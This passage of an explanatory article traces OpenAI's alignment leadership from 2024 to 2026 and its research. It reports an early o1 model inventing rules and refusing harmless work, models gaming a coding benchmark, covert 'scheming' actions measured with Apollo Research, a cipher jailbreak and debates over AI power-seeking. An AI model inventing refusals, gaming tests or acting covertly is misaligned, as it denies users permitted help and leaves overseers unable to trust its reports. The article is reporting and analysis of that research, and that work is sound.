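# Who has led alignment at OpenAI since May 2024: John Schulman, Joshua Achiam, Mia Glaese and others

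## The end of Superalignment and John Schulman's three months in charge, May to August 2024

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has put several people in charge of its alignment work since May 2024. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the result. Most of the difficulty is in those hard-to-check cases, such as judging whether a system more capable than its supervisors has done a year's engineering honestly. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led this research until May 2024, when both resigned. OpenAI dissolved their team and gave the job to John Schulman, a co-founder, who kept it for about three months. Mia Glaese later became head of alignment.

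In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever asked, "How do we ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent?" They admitted they had no solution. Existing methods relied on people supervising the system, and people could not reliably supervise something much smarter than themselves. The Superalignment team aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at large scale.

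Leike explained his resignation on X on May 17, 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities "for quite some time", that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of the departures, preserves the main posts.

OpenAI divided work on safety among several teams at that time. Schulman led post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that behaves in a particular way. Safety Systems was responsible for the safety of the models OpenAI deployed, and Preparedness tested whether a model could cause catastrophic harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI (2024) named Lilian Weng as head of Safety Systems and Aleksander Madry as head of Preparedness. Superalignment focused on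 systems that did not exist yet.

### What became of the fifth, and of the staff

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that half a dozen people who knew the team's work all said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly allocation. Researchers could also request extra "flex" capacity between budget rounds, but the leadership routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

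One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promised 20% of compute meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or small amounts followed by most of it in year four. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024, but because it dissolved the team in its first year, nobody could find out whether the company would have kept it. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another said the shortage went back to the team's beginnings. These accounts are anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but they fit what Leike had said publicly.

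About 25 people remained on the team when Leike left. OpenAI told them it was disbanding the group and would reassign them within the company. Officially, it described the change more gently, as integrating the group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024).

There is a reasonable case for spreading the Superalignment team across other groups. Several AI safety experts told Aaron Holmes of The Information that separating it from the other researchers may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it set up an us-versus-them dynamic. If the people training the next model never talk to the people worried about its risks, the safety research may go unused. Holmes also thought the critics had good reason to be sceptical, since the new arrangement appeared to put more power directly under Altman.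 Whatever the motives, the change also made it harder to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Outsiders can compare a separate team's headcount and budget with a public commitment, but once its members work in other groups, nobody can tell whether alignment is getting the promised fifth of resources.

### What Schulman brought, and what he took over

According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024), Schulman joined OpenAI's founding team in 2015, shortly after earning a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. He specialized in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that Schulman led the post-training team, led the creation of ChatGPT, and was the author of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. RetailWire's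 *John Schulman Leaving OpenAI for Rival AI Startup Anthropic* (2024) describes him as co-leader of post-training.

Schulman became known outside the field for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict what people will approve of. The first model is then trained to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

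Schulman gave Patel an example of how well such training can generalize. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi when they could do neither. His team wrote a few examples (about 30, as he remembered it) in which the assistant explained that it lacked the ability, and added them to the rest of the training data. The correction carried over to many abilities the examples hadn't mentioned. This was alignment work in the ordinary sense, but it addressed a fault that any user can spot, and RLHF was the technique that Leike and Sutskever had said in 2023 would not scale to systems smarter than people. Schulman had also worked on the harder question, as a co-author of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and, with Leike and Sutskever, of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but his reputation came from making existing models behave well.

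The New York Times reported, when the resignations became public, that Schulman would take over Leike's role. Within days, the Superalignment team no longer existed. On May 28 an OpenAI spokesperson told CIO Dive that Schulman had taken on an "expanded role as head of alignment science". The word "expanded" suggests that he added alignment to his work on post-training, as does his resignation note, in which he vouched for the state of post-training. The spokesperson said the alignment work would be "coordinated within research instead of as a separate effort". OpenAI thought this structure would serve long-term safety research better and expected its investment to grow.

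There is good evidence for Schulman's title but little for what the job involved. CIO Dive's report of the statement gives no headcount, budget or superior's name. The phrase "within research" places the post on the research side of the company, apart from Safety Systems and Preparedness, which had their own heads. It does not show how many of the 25 reassigned people worked for Schulman, or whether he could get them the computing power that Leike could not. The question of computing power matters because Kahn's sources thought Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over it. Schulman plausibly had such standing too, as a co-founder who had led the work on the company's best-known product.

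The post came with a seat on the Safety and Security Committee, which the board formed on May 28 to advise it on critical safety and security decisions. OpenAI listed directors Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman as the committee's leaders. Schulman joined as a technical and policy expert, along with Weng, Madry, head of security Matt Knight and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board.

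Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, pointed out that Altman would help oversee safety at a company whose departing safety lead had just accused it of neglecting safety. The committee could make recommendations, but decisions were left to the board, on which Altman also sat. OpenAI later turned the committee into an independent oversight committee of the board, which still exists, under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the committee in September 2026. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano had led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021. Schulman announced his departure 70 days into the committee's first 90-day review.

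### His views on alignment in the spring of 2024

Patel released his interview with Schulman on May 15, 2024, the day Leike posted "I resigned". In it, Schulman said OpenAI was about to release the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The company released that document on May 8, so Schulman was speaking before then, as head of post-training, when there was no public sign that he would take over Leike's job. The interview's release date misled some listeners into hearing it as the new alignment chief's programme.

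Patel asked what OpenAI would do if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most work that people do, arrived within a year. Schulman did not expect that, but he thought two or three years was possible. He said he would want to slow down. OpenAI might hold off on training the next, smarter version, train it only in a sealed environment, or limit how widely it deployed the current one. Since other companies would be close behind, he said, the largest developers would have to agree on limits, or the race would push each of them to compromise on safety. When Patel asked what everyone would be waiting for during such a pause, Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that."

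A pause helps only if somebody uses the time to find out how to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which was the research Superalignment had set out to do. When Patel pressed him, Schulman said that the companies could deploy once they had solved the technical problems of alignment "well enough", but he said little about how anyone would know when they had.

He preferred that companies release a series of small advances, each improving safety in step with ability, rather than hold back a large one and release it all at once, so that developers could slow down if something looked frightening. If ability jumped suddenly anyway, he would test the model in simulated deployments harsher than the real one. He would also run evaluations throughout training, both for new abilities and for signs that the model might turn against its developers. After release, he wanted other systems to monitor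 the deployed ones for trouble, so that no single safeguard had to be perfect.

Schulman was fairly relaxed about the risk from RLHF itself. He argued that a model trained this way is only trying to produce a message that a person will approve of and doesn't care about anything else in the world. He granted that long tasks with tools could be different, because a model might find strange intermediate steps useful. This relates to an old worry called instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable agent some reason to seek power. Schulman found it hard to see why a model would need to take over the world to write a small web application, but an open-ended instruction such as "make money" worried him more.

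Schulman's argument is about the model's goals, whereas the worry behind Leike and Sutskever's work on Superalignment was that people might be unable to judge the model's output. If the judge cannot tell good work from work that merely looks good, a model trained purely to win approval will learn to produce whichever is easier, even if it has no goals beyond the conversation. Schulman conceded part of this later in the interview. He said that for high-stakes uses, people would have to think about RLHF "in a much different way" and that current methods "might not be completely sufficient", but he left open what should replace them.

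Schulman's outlook was close to the one OpenAI's leaders set out that same week. In their reply to Leike, as Kahn quotes it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". Kahn read this as a turn towards testing models already under development and away from theoretical work on making later ones safe. Schulman was a natural choice for that approach because he had spent years improving models release by release. Leike and the leadership had disagreed about whether it was the right approach.

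### The first Model Spec

Schulman probably made his most durable contribution to alignment at OpenAI before he took charge of it, by helping to start the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) lists no authors. The credit to Schulman comes from Jason Wolfe, a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, who said in OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) that Schulman and Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior, started the project in 2024 and wanted from the outset to make the document public. Wolfe soon joined them and helped write the first version.

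That version began with broad objectives, such as helping the developer and the user and benefiting humanity. These were followed by a handful of rules, such as obeying the law and protecting privacy, and then a longer set of default behaviours for ordinary cases. The hard part is resolving conflicts between instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer has told a mathematics tutor to give hints but never the full solution, and a pupil tells it to ignore that and solve the problem. The model should follow the developer's instruction and keep giving hints. Schulman told Patel that he wanted this kind of detail so that the document would not be "just a bunch of nice sounding principles".

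The Spec also repairs a weakness of RLHF. A large set of human preferences contains a policy of sorts, but as Wolfe pointed out, nobody can easily tell from the data what that policy is, and a company that changes its mind has to collect the preferences again. People can debate and revise individual sentences in a written document. OpenAI at first intended the Spec as guidance for the researchers and human trainers who worked on RLHF, and said it would explore how far models could learn from the text directly. By March 2026 the Spec ran to about 100 pages, and Wolfe said that OpenAI was training its reasoning models on some policies derived from the Spec's language.

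A specification, however, only states what a model should do. Getting a model to do it is a separate problem. Superalignment was working on a third, which is how to check that a model has done what it should when its work is too difficult for the checker to evaluate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cautions that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

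### The note of August 2024

Schulman announced on August 6, 2024 that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company. He posted on X a note he had sent to colleagues, which Sodium (2024), in *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, copied to the forum LessWrong the same day. He wrote that he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and "return to hands-on technical work". At Anthropic he expected to find new perspectives and colleagues "deeply engaged with the topics I'm most interested in". He also wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research", and, in Dataconomy's paraphrase, praised OpenAI's leaders for their commitment to investing in the field. Wccftech reports that he said post-training was "in good hands".

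Leike had said nearly the opposite eleven weeks earlier, but both statements can be true. Leike described the period up to May, when his team asked for computing power and did not get it. Schulman described his own motives in August, after a reorganisation. He credited the leaders with commitment, which is easier to observe from a senior post than a completed transfer of chips. OpenAI may have treated him better than it treated Leike. It may also have made him promises that he believed and had not yet had time to test.

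The note is somewhat weaker evidence of Schulman's views because people rarely attack an employer in a farewell to colleagues. OpenAI had also required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company, as Kahn described in May. Altman said then that the company was already changing those terms, so they may not have applied to Schulman by August. Even so, he could have left the subject alone. He volunteered a denial and added praise, which is more than courtesy requires, and I see no good reason to treat this as a coded complaint.

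The first half of the note is more telling than the denial, because in it the head of alignment science at OpenAI wrote that he wanted to focus more on alignment and would do so elsewhere. His job may partly explain this. He was probably still responsible for post-training and had a committee to sit on, and managers often miss doing research. But OpenAI could presumably have offered a co-founder a research job without a team to run. He thought the colleagues he wanted were at Anthropic, and Leike was already among them.

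Later that month Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI in April, gave a much darker account. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported his estimate that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Schulman was among those who had left. Kokotajlo did not think anyone had coordinated the exits: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up". He said the company was increasingly marginalising people whose main concern was AGI safety, and he described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about the risks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

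Kokotajlo made his count from outside OpenAI, four months after he had left, though he still had friends there. His 30 included people outside the Superalignment team, and several of those who left, including Leike and Sutskever, had gone before Schulman's appointment or at the time of it. The fall from 30 to 16 therefore cannot be used to judge Schulman's three months in charge. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that he could not speak to everyone's reasons, and in Schulman's case a signed statement contradicts "giving up". If the count is roughly right, OpenAI lost close to half of a small, specialised workforce within months, whatever each person's motive. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects, which is about what OpenAI had promised in May.

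### After OpenAI

Schulman stayed at Anthropic for about six months. By February 2025 he had joined Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, according to two people with knowledge of the move cited by Fortune (2025). The company also hired Weng, who had been head of Safety Systems when Schulman was head of alignment science. Kahn's sources had linked Murati and other executives to the refusals of computing power to Superalignment. Schulman's choice to work for her fits his claim that he had not left OpenAI over that kind of grievance, though it does not prove those sources wrong.

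OpenAI kept using the document Schulman had helped to start, and in March 2026 Wolfe still credited him with it on the company's podcast. The next person with "alignment" in their title was Joshua Achiam, whom OpenAI made head of mission alignment in September 2024, a different job from the one Schulman had left.

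## Joshua Achiam and the mission alignment team, September 2024 to July 2026

Achiam had joined OpenAI as an intern in September 2017 and became a permanent employee that December, as Piedmont Exedra reported from his later court testimony. His doctoral work at Berkeley was on safe exploration, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Safe exploration is the study of how a program that learns by trial and error can avoid doing harm while it is still learning. At OpenAI he became a research scientist in AI safety, but his new job was mostly outside that technical field.

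Altman announced the appointment on September 25, 2024, the same day that Murati, McGrew and another senior researcher, Barret Zoph, said they were leaving. OpenAI was also planning to become a for-profit benefit corporation at the time. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the team "to promote the company's stated mission", which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

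The team had six or seven people. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes two tasks: explaining the mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and making sure the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. A few good writers and speakers could do the first, but the second requires some power to stop things, which neither Platformer nor Data Phoenix mentions. 吕 writes that Achiam lost a right to review new products before launch when he changed jobs in 2026, but gives no source. It is hard to see how seven people could have reviewed OpenAI's launches alongside Safety Systems and Preparedness, so the claim deserves little weight.

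### A misleading name

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz at first told readers that Achiam was OpenAI's head of alignment. Mowshowitz apologised for the error in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* (2024), where he called alignment and mission alignment "very different". Mia Glaese was already head of alignment research.

News coverage repeated the mistake when OpenAI disbanded the team in February 2026. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, wrote that OpenAI had formed the team to keep its models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Panda added that this was the second time, after Superalignment, that OpenAI had disbanded "a core safety-focused unit". In July, Gizmodo wrote that mission alignment "seems to have been the successor" to Superalignment.

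Superalignment did technical research, and Schulman and later Glaese took over responsibility for that work. Mission alignment was a much smaller team concerned with the company's conduct. OpenAI continued alignment research after that team closed in February 2026, and Gizmodo's article identifies Glaese as head of alignment in July 2026. Panda has a better case for treating the closure as some kind of safety story, since a company that drifts from a promise to benefit everyone may well take more risks.

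### What Achiam had said about catastrophic risk

Mowshowitz's essay collects several years of Achiam's posts on Twitter, and Achiam looked over a draft for major errors. In 2021 Achiam called himself "one of the x-risk people", meaning people who worry about existential risk, the possibility that AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He added that most of them would reject his view of how to prevent it. In April 2023 he wrote that the risk was "real, even if unlikely".

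Achiam put the chance that everyone would be dead by about 2032 at one in a million. For the next hundred years, he said only that the chance was "much less than 100%". He thought that anyone who gave odds of 5–10% or more that AGI would immediately and intentionally kill everyone was "absolutely not thinking clearly". In March 2024 he also called unconcerned optimism "jarring and indefensible". He took slower or less direct dangers more seriously, such as humanity gradually changing into something else, or people building a superweapon after a helpful, well-aligned AGI solved a scientific problem for them.

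Mowshowitz objected that Achiam's one-in-a-million figure leaves almost no room for the possibility that his whole picture is wrong. He granted that the claim was narrower than it first looked, because it covered only everyone being physically dead by 2032, and the world could by then be past saving with most people still alive. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* made the same point and suggested a better question for Achiam, which was how likely a violent takeover by misaligned AI is if AGI arrives by 2032. Achiam's figure would not count a takeover that killed billions and ended human control but left some people alive.

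They also disagreed about the remedy. Achiam argued in 2021 that if AI developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, such as finding hazards, ranking them and writing the analysis down, "we'll get there". He thought the field's rejection of those practices was one of the dumbest mistakes that very smart people had ever made. Mowshowitz thought the practices were necessary but nowhere near sufficient, because the threats from AI are so much wider. I think Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. Hazard analysis works best when engineers can list the ways a system can fail and test for them, and an AI that behaves well only during tests would defeat that method. Mowshowitz still thought someone who believed strongly in ordinary safety practice would do OpenAI a lot of good, given what else was going on there.

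Achiam's most technical post, from March 2023, attacked instrumental convergence, which Schulman also doubted. Achiam pointed out that for any goal of the form "make X true", one can write a longer goal, "make X true by means of this exact series of actions". A goal that specifies every action leaves no room for seizing power along the way. If nearly all possible goals are harmless in this way, and those that lead to power-seeking are a "set of measure zero" (so sparse that a random draw would almost surely miss them), then an AI whose goal is slightly wrong will almost surely be harmless. Achiam did not claim to know that goals are distributed this way, but he complained that people worried about existential risk assumed the opposite without proof.

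Mowshowitz replied that the goals people would plausibly give an AI are nothing like a random draw. People use a capable agent because they don't want to spell out every step, and almost any big goal gives whoever pursues it a reason to gather money, information or influence. This answers the measure-zero argument but doesn't refute Achiam's weaker point that the question calls for investigation, and Mowshowitz agreed that testing should continue.

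Achiam and Mowshowitz agreed most on how AI would gain power. In April 2023 Achiam wrote that an AI "won't have to take what it is given freely", because there was market demand for handing over complex decisions with little human oversight. He thought the answer was detailed work in each field, such as finding ways to stop an AI from making financial decisions that risk a wipeout or to cap the resources it can use to retrain itself. Mowshowitz agreed about the problem but doubted this solution, because buyers want general agents that can act on vague instructions, and safeguards written for one narrow task at a time would not cover those agents.

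Achiam seems to have changed his mind about how fast AI will progress. In November 2022 he called the timelines he was hearing "way, way out of connection to reality", but in February 2026 he wrote that an intelligence revolution was "poised to transform the world over just a few years".

Mowshowitz ended the essay by saying that his exchanges with Achiam had left him optimistic about further dialogue. He also feared that Achiam's dismissiveness might shut out the people with the strongest concerns, which would have made it harder to do a job that involved listening to worried colleagues.

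### The subpoenas of October 2025

Achiam showed most clearly how he thought an employee should behave a year into the job, when Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that had worked on California's AI safety law, accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reports Calvin's allegations that OpenAI was using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext and had implied that Musk secretly funded Encode. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the Midas Project, a group critical of the company's restructuring. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to "bury us in paperwork" while two state attorneys general were deciding whether to approve that restructuring.

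Achiam replied to Calvin in a thread written in a personal capacity. He began by writing that, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he would say "this doesn't seem great". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he also defended OpenAI, saying that it had a legitimate reason to take part in debates on regulation and that "Elon is certainly out to get us".

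Achiam evidently believed that a loyal employee could criticise OpenAI in public and stay. His post was brave, but it also suggests that he had little authority. Whether a company with a charitable mission should send legal demands to tiny nonprofits is clearly a question of mission alignment, yet the head of mission alignment raised it on social media, in his own name, and thought it might end his career. He may have argued the point internally and lost, or nobody may have asked him. Either way, his office had not settled the matter before it became public.

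### Chief futurist

Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in recent weeks and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI called this a "routine reorganisation", and Panda noted that nobody outside the company knew where they had gone. The explanation is believable for a small group whose work was largely communication, which other departments can do. It is less convincing for the other half of the team's brief, because once the staff had dispersed, nobody at OpenAI had a title that made them answerable for whether the company kept to its mission.

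Achiam became "chief futurist", which Panda took to mean that he would ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Achiam described his goal more modestly in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, as supporting that mission "by studying how the world will change in response to AI, AGI, and beyond". He had one colleague, Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and for the government. They planned to publish ideas and research and to talk to experts.

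One of their two themes was how AI might interact with world events and other sciences in ways nobody intended. Achiam compared this to the web, which brought online shopping but also let people download designs for 3D-printed guns. The other theme was test-time compute, letting a model think for longer to get a better answer. If more computing power produces better answers, whoever can afford the most gains an edge, and Achiam expected this to affect markets, investment, scientific progress and contests between nations.

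An early product was a paper on international security that Achiam wrote with Pruet and other colleagues. According to Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, its main point was that forecasts of AI's effects differ so widely that the uncertainty is itself dangerous, because it gives states more room to miscalculate. The announcement and Baker's summary both appeared in the newsletter of OpenAI's global affairs department. Later that month, Achiam discussed AGI with a member of that department at a public online event listed by OpenAI. His new job kept the outward-facing half of his old one, but he did not mention checking OpenAI's own conduct when he described it.

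### In court, and out of the company

On May 13, 2026, Achiam testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. The jury had to consider whether they had betrayed the company's charitable purpose to enrich insiders, as Musk claimed, which was close to the question Achiam's team had existed to ask.

Achiam described a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving OpenAI's board. Musk said that Tesla would increase its own AI work and that he wanted to move towards AGI faster than OpenAI had. Achiam told him that a race to AGI was an "unsafe proposition", and Musk, by Achiam's account, called him a "jackass". According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Musk denied this in his own testimony and said he might have used a friendlier phrase, such as "don't be a jackass". At the next meeting, Dario Amodei, then a colleague and now the head of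 Anthropic, gave Achiam a trophy inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

Achiam also praised Altman and Brockman and told the jury that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and to its mission. Miller (2026) reported in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* that he was one of several witnesses who disputed Musk's claims that day. Piedmont Exedra reported that he agreed under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, but Lopatto reported that he had already sold more than $10 million worth of shares and still held millions of dollars' worth. Achiam had risked his career over the subpoenas seven months earlier, so he was probably not just protecting his shares, but the jurors had good reason to take that financial interest into account.

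On July 7, 2026 (July 8 in Beijing, hence the later date in some reports), Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month. According to 吕's summary of the post, he gave no specific cause and said he had thought about it for a long time. He wrote that the whole world now knew the "secret" of what AI could do, so he could pursue the mission outside a leading lab as well as inside one. 吕 reads the departure as part of an exodus of safety staff and describes the futurist job as a nominal post into which OpenAI had moved him. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) likewise lists him among departures from the safety and alignment teams, next to Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, who left the same month. Achiam's stated reasons neither support nor exclude 吕's reading, though they are consistent with his work having become writing and speaking about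 AI's effects, which he could do anywhere.

OpenAI had already closed one small advisory group. In October 2024, a month after it created the mission alignment team, it dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. No launch, contract or policy is publicly known to have changed because of either team. This is only weak evidence that they had little influence, since the public seldom learns when advisers succeed. But Achiam had an unusually good opportunity to name such a change when he testified for OpenAI about its commitment to safety, and the news coverage of his testimony focused on something he had said to Musk six years before his team existed.

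## Mia Glaese and the alignment and model behavior teams, 2024 to mid-2026

While Achiam worked on the company's mission, Mia Glaese ran alignment research on its models. It is unclear exactly when she took over, or who ran the work between Schulman's departure and her start. Schulman announced his departure in early August 2024, and Glaese was already head of alignment research when Mowshowitz wrote about Achiam later that year, so any gap lasted a few months at most. Many alignment researchers had already left OpenAI. According to Fortune, those who had left by late August included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jonathan Uesato, who had worked with Glaese at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

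Glaese's job covered more than alignment. In the February 2026 Latent Space podcast episode *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, she introduced herself as a vice president of research whose teams were Codex, human data and alignment. Codex is OpenAI's software engineering agent, and the human data team organises the people whose judgements are used to train and test models. The host's written introduction lists a testing team, Frontier Evals, instead of Codex, but Glaese described Frontier Evals as a team hers worked with, so her own list is the better guide. The head of alignment was therefore also responsible for a product, and had to weigh safety against product work herself. Leike had complained that safety lost out to products.

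### Sparrow and the trouble with judges

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot they built at DeepMind. In ordinary RLHF, a person might reject an answer because it is rude, false or dull, but the data doesn't record the reason. Glaese and her colleagues split good conduct into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening." They gave each participant one rule, asked them to talk the chatbot into breaking it, then asked whether it had. In a separate task, people chose the best of several replies. The researchers trained one reward model to predict rule-breaking and others to predict preference, then used both kinds of score to train Sparrow.

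Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the conversations in which someone tried to make it. It could also search the web and show its evidence, which supported its factual answers 78% of the time.

Glaese and her colleagues said they had picked the rules to test the method and did not claim the list was complete. They also acknowledged that the people judging Sparrow sometimes disagreed about whether it had broken a rule, and that the training could make some biases worse, because each rule applied to a single conversation and some biases only show up across many. Flattery, which later embarrassed OpenAI, is hard to catch for much the same reason, since one agreeable reply breaks no obvious rule and most of the harm comes from many such replies together.

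In 2024 OpenAI's human data team ran into faults in SWE-bench, a test from a Princeton laboratory that gives a coding agent a real software problem and runs automatic checks on its solution. Agents were failing some problems because the problems were faulty. OpenAI hired nearly a hundred software engineers to review the test's problems, had three experts judge each one independently, and kept 500. By February 2026 Glaese and her colleague Olivia Watkins wanted the field to stop using that cleaned-up version too. OpenAI had re-examined 138 problems that models struggled with and found faults in more than half. Some of the checks required a particular function name that the task didn't mention.

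GPT-5.2, a newer model, passed some problems that should have been close to impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail memorized from a later version of the same public code. Glaese told Latent Space that the test had started to measure how well an agent could guess a name. The test's faults are a small, well-documented case of careful experts failing to write down what they wanted. Somewhat encouragingly, Watkins said the faults were much easier to find with a strong agent's attempted solution to compare against.

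### Teaching a model the policy itself

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, published in December 2024, describes a way to teach reasoning models the text of the rules, whereas Sparrow learned its rules only through scores. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Glaese is the last of the paper's fifteen authors, a place that usually goes to a senior researcher.

OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model requests, each with the relevant safety policy, and has it write out its reasoning and an answer that refer to the policy. A reward model with access to the policy filters out the poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model has to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the same reward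 model scores new answers.

People write the policies and sort the requests by type, but nobody has to write or label answers. That makes the method far cheaper to scale up than Sparrow, which needed human judges throughout. The method also relies heavily on the reward model.

In OpenAI's main example, a user asks in a simple cipher for untraceable ways to pay for a pornographic website and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, works out that the cipher is a trick, checks the policy on helping people evade the police, and refuses.

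OpenAI (2024) published safety scores that month comparing o1, a reasoning model trained this way, with the older GPT-4o. On its hardest set of harmful requests, o1 avoided an unsafe answer 92% of the time and GPT-4o 71%. o1 also answered more of the harmless requests that included an image (96%, compared with 48% for GPT-4o), though it did slightly worse on harmful requests with images (96% safe, down from 99%). OpenAI also tested the mathematics tutor from the first Model Spec, with a user trying to trick it into giving away the solution. When the instruction not to do so came in the system message, GPT-4o followed it 33% of the time and o1 95%. OpenAI had separately trained o1 for this on examples of conflicting instructions. Since o1 differed from GPT-4o in several ways, including the reasoning itself, these scores can't show how much of the gain came from teaching it the policies.

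The method also has a weakness, because a model that works from remembered rules can misremember them. OpenAI ran an automatic monitor for deception over about 102,000 responses from o1-preview, an early version of o1. The monitor flagged 180, and in 91 of those the model had made up a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one example, o1 refused to draft a study plan for a university application because it had decided that this would be academic "doping".

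Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, called this good work for everyday safety but wrote that as OpenAI's main alignment strategy it would "scare the hell out of me". A model can know all the rules and still follow them in ways nobody wanted, and the rules themselves may be wrong. He worried most that, because the AI is trained on its own judgements, a bad starting point could get worse with each round. People check the results afterwards, but they catch only the problems they can recognise. He compared the method to telling someone to slow down and consult the manual, which works if that person already agrees with you about what is right and the manual captures it. He also noted that OpenAI's tests used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) designed to beat models that don't reason about policy.

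I find the point about the manual hard to answer, and a better grasp of written rules leaves Superalignment's problem about where it was.

Experiments also suggest that the training doesn't fully remove unsafe behavior. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used stronger reasoning models to teach safety reasoning to six small open models. The small models learned to reason about safety but still sometimes gave harmful answers. When asked the same question eight times, they often answered safely in more than half of the attempts, even if they had given an unsafe answer on a single try.

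The unsafe answers also looked more like the original model's answers from before the safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang measured this similarity inside the network, then picked the least similar of eight answers. This cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average across three tests but somewhat reduced general ability. The exact numbers may not carry over to OpenAI's models, because the models tested were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and learned from a different, stronger model, whereas OpenAI's models generate their own examples. The result is still a good reason to test whether the original model's behavior persists beneath the new reasoning.

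### A harder test, in September 2025

OpenAI later tried the method on scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. This problem was closer to the one Superalignment had taken on. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports the study, which OpenAI conducted with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The announcement names no individual researchers, so it is unclear whether Glaese's own team did OpenAI's part, but she had helped to develop the training method.

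The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They taught two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, a short specification that forbade covert actions and required the model to report any it noticed. If the model could not comply, it had to refuse and tell a person. They ran 26 evaluations covering more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately so that they would not resemble the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

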